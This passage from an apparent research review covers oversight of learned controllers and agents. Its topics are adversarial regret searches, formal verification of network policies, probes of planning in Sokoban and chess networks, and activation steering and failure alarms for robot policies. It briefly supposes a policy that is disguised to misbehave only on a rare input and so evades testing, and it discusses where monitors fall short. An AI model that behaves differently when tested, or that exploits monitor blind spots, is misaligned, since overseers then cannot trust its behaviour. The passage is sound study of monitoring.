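The maximum is the worst regret possible under any permitted conditions, and $e^{*}$ stands for the conditions that cause it. The term $\varepsilon$ is how far the outer search falls short of the largest gap it could have measured. The term $\delta(e^{*})$ is how far the practical reference falls short of the best one in its class under $e^{*}$.

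A discovered failure is solid evidence that the controller can do at least that badly. If a reference policy earned 60 points more than the controller under permitted conditions, the controller's worst-case regret is at least 60, apart from measurement error. A stronger reference could only widen the gap. Similarly, each adversary in Go gives a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could achieve.

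The formula also sets an upper limit, but only if both error terms are known. If $\varepsilon$ were at most 5 and $\delta(e^{*})$ at most 10, finding a regret of 60 would mean that the worst case was at most 75. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a search done by RL, which can converge on a mediocre answer. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that any particular search will come close to the worst case. Finding only a small regret after a long search therefore doesn't prove safety.

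The result also covers only the conditions the operator allowed and the reward the operator chose. A regret search could have exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal only if the search could move the coin. A reference policy that fetched the moved coin would then have scored far higher than the agent.

### When searches disagree

*CCLab* seems to contradict REGUARD's poor results for learned controllers. Its researchers trained an RL adversary to vary a link's bandwidth so that a congestion controller would use as little of it as possible. An early version switched the link between 1 and 96 megabits per second, so they limited how sharply the bandwidth could change on average. They also penalised the adversary for lowering a controller's use of the link without at least the normal queuing delay. Under the strongest attacks, the learned controllers Orca and Canopy lost 12 and 7 percentage points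 of bandwidth use, while four controllers designed by people lost between 17 and 30.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. *CCLab* compared each controller with its own performance on randomly varying links, while Hè and colleagues compared it with the best alternative under the same conditions. The bandwidth tests in *CCLab* included neither Sage nor BBR and didn't vary packet loss directly. A third study, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, analysed 6,270 data flows and found almost the opposite of *CCLab*: the learned controllers did poorly when bandwidth and delay changed, but coped well with losses not caused by congestion. It also found that Sage became unstable outside the range of conditions it was trained on. These results don't support a general verdict on learned controllers, so an operator has to test the one it intends to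 use.

The *CCLab* results also show how far a search can fall short of the worst case. The adversary trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's use of the link to 86.8%, while one trained against a different controller, Vegas, reduced it to 75.7% under the same bandwidth limits. Testing Cubic only with the adversary trained against it would have missed more than half of the damage.

Retraining worked better for Orca than for Sage. After training on the adversary's bandwidth patterns, Orca used 91.7% of the link under attack, up from 85.5%, and its performance under ordinary conditions changed by less than one percentage point.

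### Proving a property over a range of inputs

Formal verification can prove that a certain kind of failure is impossible. The user states a property that should hold for every input in some range, and a program called a solver proves it, returns a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

A solver can't try every input, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it calculates limits on what the network can output. Take a toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 3:

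$$y = 2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 5. Over the whole range, the first term can be as high as 6 and the second as low as 0, so this rough calculation only shows that $y$ is at most 6, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver can then split the range into three pieces. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $y$ is at most 2. Between 1 and 2 it is at most 4, and between 2 and 3 it is at most 6 − 1 = 5. These bounds prove the property for every value of $x$. A real policy has many inputs and hundreds of ReLUs, so the number of pieces can grow enormously.

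Earlier studies of network controllers mostly verified behaviour around single inputs chosen by an expert. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead verify properties over wide ranges, by comparing what a policy does in two similar situations:

$$f(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)) \le d \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all permitted } s$$

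Here $x$ is any input in the range $X$, $s$ is a small change to it, $f$ measures the resulting change in the action, and $d$ is the largest change allowed. A robustness property requires that small changes in the readings never change the action much. A monotonicity property requires the action to move in a sensible direction. For Pensieve, for example, a small rise in measured network speed should not greatly lower video quality.

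The diffRL tool gives the solver two linked copies of the policy, one receiving $x$ and the other $x+s$. It then splits the property into separate queries. Pensieve chooses from six quality levels, so there are six possible drops of three or more levels, and the solver checks whether any of them can happen. If it rules out all six, the property holds. Each query had a ten-minute limit, and diffRL could send it to up to three solvers that work in different ways.

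The results depended heavily on how much of the input range the property covered. For the congestion controller Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties when each input was limited to 70% of its range. Over the full range, two solvers ran out of time on every property, and the third found a violation of each. Aurora has nine inputs, so limiting each to 70% of its range covers only about 4% of all possible combinations (0.7⁹). Real traffic may fall mostly within that 4%, but the proofs don't establish this.

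For Pensieve, the solvers settled most queries at 60% and 80% of each input's range, but many more queries timed out at 100%. Using several solvers helped a lot, since for about 60% of the answered queries on the larger of two Pensieve networks, only one of the two suitable solvers could settle the query. The smaller network earned nearly the same reward and left about 45% fewer queries unresolved, so a developer who wants a verifiable policy has good reason to keep the network small.

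The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, an agent that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the agent's inputs by just 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find that exact combination of inputs.

### Whether verification is practical

Hè and colleagues call formal verification impractical for controllers such as Sage. Proving a minimum throughput would require a mathematical model of Sage's neural network, the Linux software that sends its packets, the queues along the route and the changing link, interacting over hundreds of round trips. Zangooei and colleagues instead check single decisions, and their proofs hold for any history that leads to inputs in the chosen range. Both positions can be right, because proving something about each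 decision is much easier than proving something about the outcome of a long series of them.

Zangooei and colleagues suggest that a congestion controller should send less when packet loss rises. Sage's collapse on the lossy link is consistent with that property, since Sage responded to loss by sending far less. A robustness property might have caught the size of the cut, but not the slow recovery afterwards, which REGUARD found by running whole connections. Zangooei and colleagues also point out that a policy that always takes the same action would pass all their tests and be useless.

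Counterexamples can also be unrealistic, because a solver may return a combination of readings that no real network could produce. Hè and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that alter a controller's inputs directly. Proofs remain valid, since a property that holds for both possible and impossible inputs holds for the possible ones. But someone has to review each violation and, if necessary, exclude impossible combinations before running the solver again. REGUARD avoids most of this work because it finds failures by running the controller on an emulated or simulated system.

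The method also restricts which policies an operator can verify. Aurora originally used a smoother function than the ReLU. Many solvers can't handle that function, so Zangooei and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs, and their result applies only to the retrained version. Large models that process camera images would be far harder to verify than these controllers, which have at most a few dozen inputs.

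A proof doesn't rely on the policy behaving the same way in tests as in use. A policy that misbehaved only after one rare combination of readings, whether because of a training accident or deliberate disguise, could pass a long search. But a proof would fail if that combination lay within the verified range and the misbehaviour broke the stated property. The guarantee holds only until the policy changes. Some of the properties that Zangooei and colleagues proved for Pensieve partway through its training no longer held after more training, so an operator would have to repeat the proof after every update.

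## Reading plans inside game-playing agents

Searches and proofs test what a policy does with a given input. An overseer with access to the network can also examine its internal activity, called activations. If an agent plans several moves ahead, the overseer may be able to read the plan from these activations in time to stop it. Researchers have found such plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and signs of look-ahead in a chess network.

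### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen concept from a network's activations. Researchers run the agent, save its activations, label each saved example with the right answer, and train the probe to predict the labels. For each possible answer $k$, the probe computes a score:

$$\ell_k = w_k^{\mathsf{T}} g + b_k$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations, and the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Suppose a probe reads two activations of a LunarLander policy, 2.0 and −1.0, to predict whether the main engine will fire in the next ten steps, and both constants are zero. If the weights for "yes" are 0.5 and −1.0, its score is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. If the weights for "no" are −0.5 and 0.5, its score is −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5. The probe therefore predicts that the engine will fire.

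An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that information can be left over from earlier processing and never affect the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method. For example, the lander's speed is one of the policy's inputs, so a probe could probably recover it from the first layer even if the policy ignored it. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

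A causal intervention tests whether the agent uses the information. The researcher changes the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This test can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes interventions that leave some of the targeted information in place, and others that work mostly by damaging related information. Making the lander crash shows very little, since almost any damage to the network could do that. An intervention is much more convincing if it makes the lander touch down on a different spot that the researcher chose beforehand.

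### Probing a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A log of fifty moves (up, down, left or right) gives little idea of which box the agent plans to push to which target.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move. The network learned by RL over 250 million steps, without a model of the game's rules or a built-in search procedure. Networks of this type solve more levels when they have extra time before the first move. Planning could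 explain this, but so could a complicated set of learned habits.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so the researchers could label a position only after the game had ended.

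They then used probes to look for these two concepts. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had five possible outputs, so they had 160 weights. For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on the board itself. If those had done equally well, the original probes could have been computing the agent's likely route from information about the board instead of reading the agent's plan.

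On most boards, "never" is the right answer for many squares, so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving it. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score at most 0.2. The probes that read the agent's memory scored far higher than those that read the board. Including neighbouring squares in the memory probes' input barely improved their scores, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square's position in its memory.

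The researchers next drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board to see how the plan developed. The arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent abandoned a blocked route or switched a box to a different target. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 more updates. The probes' predictions became more accurate during those updates, as expected if the agent was still refining its plan. The evidence that the agent compares good plans with bad ones is weaker than the evidence that it has a plan, because most of it comes from individual examples, such as those of abandoned routes.

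Finally, they tried to change the plan. A trained probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer, and adding these weights to the memory of a square should make the network treat that answer as true:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the trained probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to squares at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with weights of similar size from untrained probes.

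| Layer changed | Agent took the long route | Same, with untrained weights | Box took the long route | Same, with untrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Untrained weights sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, so some of the successes may have come just from disturbing the network along the short route. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where disturbance alone almost never worked.

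The agent's training history supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately probes could read the two concepts from a saved version, the more that version tended to benefit from extra time before its first move.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same type and found that they could read its plan directly. The 32 numbers for each square form 32 channels per layer, each a grid the size of the board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found that many of them each correspond to one direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right.

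The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels: 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the movement of the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark the positions of objects, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no label because the researchers could find no clear pattern in them.

To test this classification, they erased the channels' memory at each step, so that their values depended only on the current observation and the other channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The 10.5% drop shows that the non-path channels, more than half of them unlabelled, also contribute to the agent's play.

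The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this on 10,000 recorded steps:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

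The 99.7% result is weaker evidence about the plan than the box-movement result, because its channels feed the part of the network that outputs the action, so editing them is close to editing the action itself. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

The 20.7% for the agent-movement probe is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported, but the tests were different. Bush and colleagues kept intervening throughout levels designed to have two routes, while this test measured whether an edit could change one action on an ordinary level. Taufeeque and colleagues think that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which makes them better at predicting behaviour than at controlling it.

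### How the network builds and discards a route

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out what the connections between the channels do. The network first puts high values in the path channels near boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen each route about one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

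Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels. The kernels that lengthen a route also carry these negative values back along it, erasing its last few squares and leaving room for an alternative. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

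They used this knowledge to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

The researchers also found a small difference between the training reward and what the network seems to optimize for. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so shorter routes earned a higher reward. But the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows how an overseer who understands a network's method could predict a mistake and then test for it.

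### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network, normally combines the network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

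The dataset started as 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line of play. Removing those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong left about 22,500. Below, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. They ran Leela on both positions, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the run on the altered position into the run on the original. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the square's original activations had contained information Leela used to choose that move.

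The square where the piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the square the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands.

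Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Zeroing one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of that type in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

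These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, which are a small and unusual part of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence is weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by such patterns and found that the component Jenner and colleagues identified matters a lot in some groups and much less in others. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. In 609 puzzles with two lines that were about equally good, disrupting a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, which suggests that it evaluates both. Cruz doesn't think the experiments can settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

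### When the move doesn't follow the plan

An overseer reads a plan to learn what the agent will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that Leela can find the winning move internally and then play a different one. They fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that normally produces the final move, to see which move the network would have chosen at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

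The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In 97% of the failures, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose. But most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

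A monitor that read Leela's look-ahead would have predicted many sacrifices that Leela never made. The Sokoban probes are less prone to this error because they were trained on the agent's later actions, while the chess probes were trained on the best line of play. Whatever labels a probe is trained on, an overseer needs to know how often the agent departs from the plan the probe finds, especially in rare situations.

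### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These studies all looked for ideas that people already had, such as a route or a future move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did the same, and found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

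They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search rejected. They then looked for a direction in its activations, $v$, that separates the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\mathsf{T}} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\mathsf{T}} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The activations $z_t^{+}$ come from step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ from the same step of a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step up to the last, $T$. For concepts AlphaZero seems to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, pushes most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested a version of this method on concepts people had already labelled. The condition held in about 99%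 of new examples for simple concepts about the pieces, but in only about 75% for the concepts that another chess program, Stockfish, uses to evaluate positions.

Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were not useful new ideas, so they applied two filters. They first tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

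Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. They tried a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

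The study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say, because it had so few participants. The grandmasters could have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations.

The grandmasters became better at predicting the moves of an agent that plays better than they do, which is useful for oversight, but oversight requires much more. They learned from examples, without a name or description for any concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear what the examples have in common. The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer. Anyone who learned Go from KataGo this way could have picked up its blind spot for large rings of stones. A test of oversight would include positions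 where the agent is wrong and measure whether people who had studied its concepts were better at noticing its mistakes.

### Predicting the next five actions

Knowing what an agent is about to do may be enough to monitor it, even if nobody understands why it acts that way. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained separate networks to predict the next five actions of four kinds of Sokoban agent. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

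Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. When the predictor had only the board and the current action, it was right about MuZero 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when it also had the line of play that MuZero had explored most, and the improvement for Thinker was similar. MuZero plans again at every step, so it may not follow even that line.

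The other two agents have no explicit plan that the predictor could read. One is a network of the type that Bush and colleagues studied, and the other, IMPALA, is a simpler network that doesn't appear to plan. Access to their activations improved the predictions only moderately. The predictor received the raw activations and had to learn what they meant from at most 50,000 recorded steps.

The researchers also painted one empty square blue, which had no effect on the game or the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would move onto it within five steps. The two agents' activations didn't help at all with this prediction, probably because the agents had learned to ignore the colour. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a monitor may need to warn about something the designer left out of the reward, such as a fragile object in a robot's path. Explicit planners have an advantage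 because their designers can train the learned world model to track such things.

The alternative is to run a copy of the agent in a learned model of its environment and watch what it does. For the two agents without explicit plans, this worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the learned model was nearly perfect. Chung and colleagues then made accurate modelling harder by using a smaller model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. The smaller model sometimes let the agent push a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared from the model's predictions.

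Under these conditions, action predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on explicit plans. A poor model can put the simulated agent in situations it never met in training, where it may behave differently from the real agent. A planner's planned moves can still predict its next actions well even if the planner gets some details of the future wrong. Neither method was consistently better at predicting visits to the blue square. Chung and colleagues also warn that a false prediction of danger could lead an operator to shut down an agent that was about to behave safely.

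### Beyond small, visible worlds

An agent playing Sokoban or chess normally sees the whole board. Both networks keep separate activations for each square, so the researchers could guess that information about a square would be stored there. A network controller such as Sage takes in traffic readings, which have no board-like layout, and a robot's camera may not show the most important object. Researchers have trained probes on robot models too, but they can't simply read a route from a grid in those models.

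Probes also find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Bush and colleagues chose two that suit Sokoban, and both describe the agent's route rather than its goal. A similar probe on the CoinRun agent might have shown that it was about to run past a coin, but probably only on a level where somebody had moved the coin. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel, which relies less on advance guesses, but they left 21 channels unexplained in a small network. Schut and colleagues' method doesn't need labels, but it produces concepts that are hard to name.

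At least some of the work also has to be repeated for each new network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, and a simple program could label the channels. This is encouraging for an operator who retrains the same design on the same task, but less so for one who changes the design or the task.

AI systems may eventually do much of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network, but no web access, and asked them whether the network forms plans. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 76%. The original paper may have been in the models' training data, but other research systems built on some of the same models recovered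 at most 19%, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The teams were good at finding concepts with probes but worse at designing interventions to show that the network uses those concepts. They also missed that it plans from both ends of a route.

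## Monitoring the internal activity of robot policies

Most VLA models begin as models of images and text. After they learn to control a robot, some of the concepts they learned from text remain readable, although researchers cannot draw the policy's plan on a board as they can for a game-playing policy.

### From images and words to motor commands

A VLA model converts the camera images and the written instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of an image or a piece of a word. A stack of layers then combines and transforms the tokens. OpenVLA also outputs its movements as tokens, while π0.5 generates continuous values. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second network in π0.5, called the action expert, takes in activations from the language model's layers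 and gradually turns random noise into a smooth sequence of movements.

Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Many reassign some rarely used tokens to stand for movements. The finished model outputs only those tokens but keeps the rest of its vocabulary. Learning to imitate movements doesn't require it to lose concepts such as "slow" or "cup".

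### Activating "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such concepts in the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Each neuron $i$ adds a fixed list of numbers, $w_i$, multiplied by its activation $f_i(x)$, which depends on the input. Because $w_i$ has the same form as the model's final output, the researchers could calculate which tokens the neuron makes more likely. One neuron's top tokens included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys", so they labelled it as representing mice and keyboards. They counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern.

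Researchers labelled ten random neurons per layer in π0 and in PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which π0 was built, and found meaningful patterns about equally often in both. They concluded that robot training rewired fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for action prediction, and that many of the rest still represent clear concepts. However, their standard for a meaningful pattern, four tokens in 30, is lenient, and a neuron's label doesn't show how the neuron affects the robot.

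To test that, Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 neurons related to a concept and held their activations at a fixed value while the model ran. In a simulation of household tasks, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The effect varied widely with the number of neurons and the strength of the activation, and was close to zero in the weakest case.

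They also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens, on a real robot arm. They first trained it on demonstrations that varied in speed and height, without labelling the variations. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest, but "high" and "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast. Activating random neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the labels mattered. In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers calculated how far each steered version would have moved it, so the result doesn't show how the arm would behave if steered throughout a task.

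Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can vary between models and tasks. An operator who activated the "slow" neurons near a person might make the robot freeze while holding something hot.

### Replaying one task during another

Two studies that first appeared in March 2026 tested larger interventions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared five VLA models and a policy without language in more than 420,000 runs. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then copied them into the model at every step while it attempted a different task. The robot should have looked for a cup in the new scene if the activations represented "pick up the cup", or repeated the old movement if they represented a path through space.

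π0.5 followed the old path 99.6% of the time. Two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, did so only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, although the copied activations still reduced their success at the new task to zero. (These percentages leave out steps where the movement was about equally close to both paths.)

The copied activations made a real robot arm running π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never performed that task without them. When Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, and sometimes closed its gripper on nothing.

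They conclude that the action expert stores movements as coordinates rather than as actions on objects. But for π0.5 they replaced activations in only the last two of the expert's 18 layers, which is close to replacing the commands themselves. Any policy might have converted "the cup" into a location by that stage. Without the copied activations, the real arm reached for the moved object, so some part of the model was using the object's current position.

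The models also held information that they didn't always act on. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction each model had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Instructions mattered more when the scene allowed several goals. In one such set of tasks, an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%.

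### Steering with a target

Buurmeijer and colleagues instead train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to predict a feature of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it will lift an object. If the prediction $\hat\xi$ is above a chosen maximum, a controller adds the smallest change to the activations that brings it back to the limit:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

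Here $W$ is the probe's list of weights. Suppose the weights are 3 and 4, the predicted lift is 0.15 metres and the maximum is 0.10. The controller changes the two activations by −0.006 and −0.008, which lowers the prediction by 0.05, to the maximum. When the prediction is within the limits, the controller does nothing. The procedure adds about 1% to the model's computing time.

The researchers tested it on a real robot running π0.5, with 50 runs for each method and task. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice:

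| Preferred choice | No steering | Changed instruction | Häon's method | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction stays within the limits. The robot's behaviour can still break them, as it did in a quarter of the mug runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety. They also fitted the observers to unsteered runs of the same tasks, so the results don't show how well an observer would work in a different kitchen. For simple limits on height, clipping the robot's commands also worked well and needed no access to its activations.

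### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that changing a model's activations can change a robot's movements in a predicted direction. Their results differ on how reliable individual features are. Häon's method increased the preferred choice in all three real-robot tasks, but when Buurmeijer and colleagues used it in simulation to try to make a robot grasp a wine bottle by its base, the rate of such grasps fell from 28% to 3%. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same concept.

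Where the researchers intervened partly explains why the perfect results with the banana and the glass bowl may seem to contradict the claim that movements are tied to coordinates. Buurmeijer and colleagues changed the language model, while Grant and colleagues changed the action expert in their main test. Grant and colleagues found that editing the language side could restore the choice of goal in four of the five models, so a model could choose an object in one part and plan a path to its location in another. They also point out that steering a single feature can't show whether a model has learned about an object or its usual location, since the two go together in training.

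Buurmeijer's observers average the activations of all the tokens in a layer. When Grant and colleagues replaced the activations of π0.5's action tokens with a reconstruction based on their average, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction was accurate by the usual statistical measure. The studies averaged different parts of the model, so both results can be right. An average may be good enough to predict a behaviour but leave out details the robot needs to move.

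### From activations to a failure alarm

An overseer may not need to know which concept a robot is using if its activations show that it is about to fail. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a small network to detect this across many tasks. At each step, it takes the activations $e_t$ from the VLA model's last layer, before the model turns them into an action, and produces a number between 0 and 1. One version of SAFE adds these numbers up:

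$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

The function $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. If the outputs for four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.7. Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. It needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

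Conformal prediction sets a separate alarm threshold for each step of the run, equal to the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. If the thresholds for those four steps were 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, the alarm would go off at the fourth.

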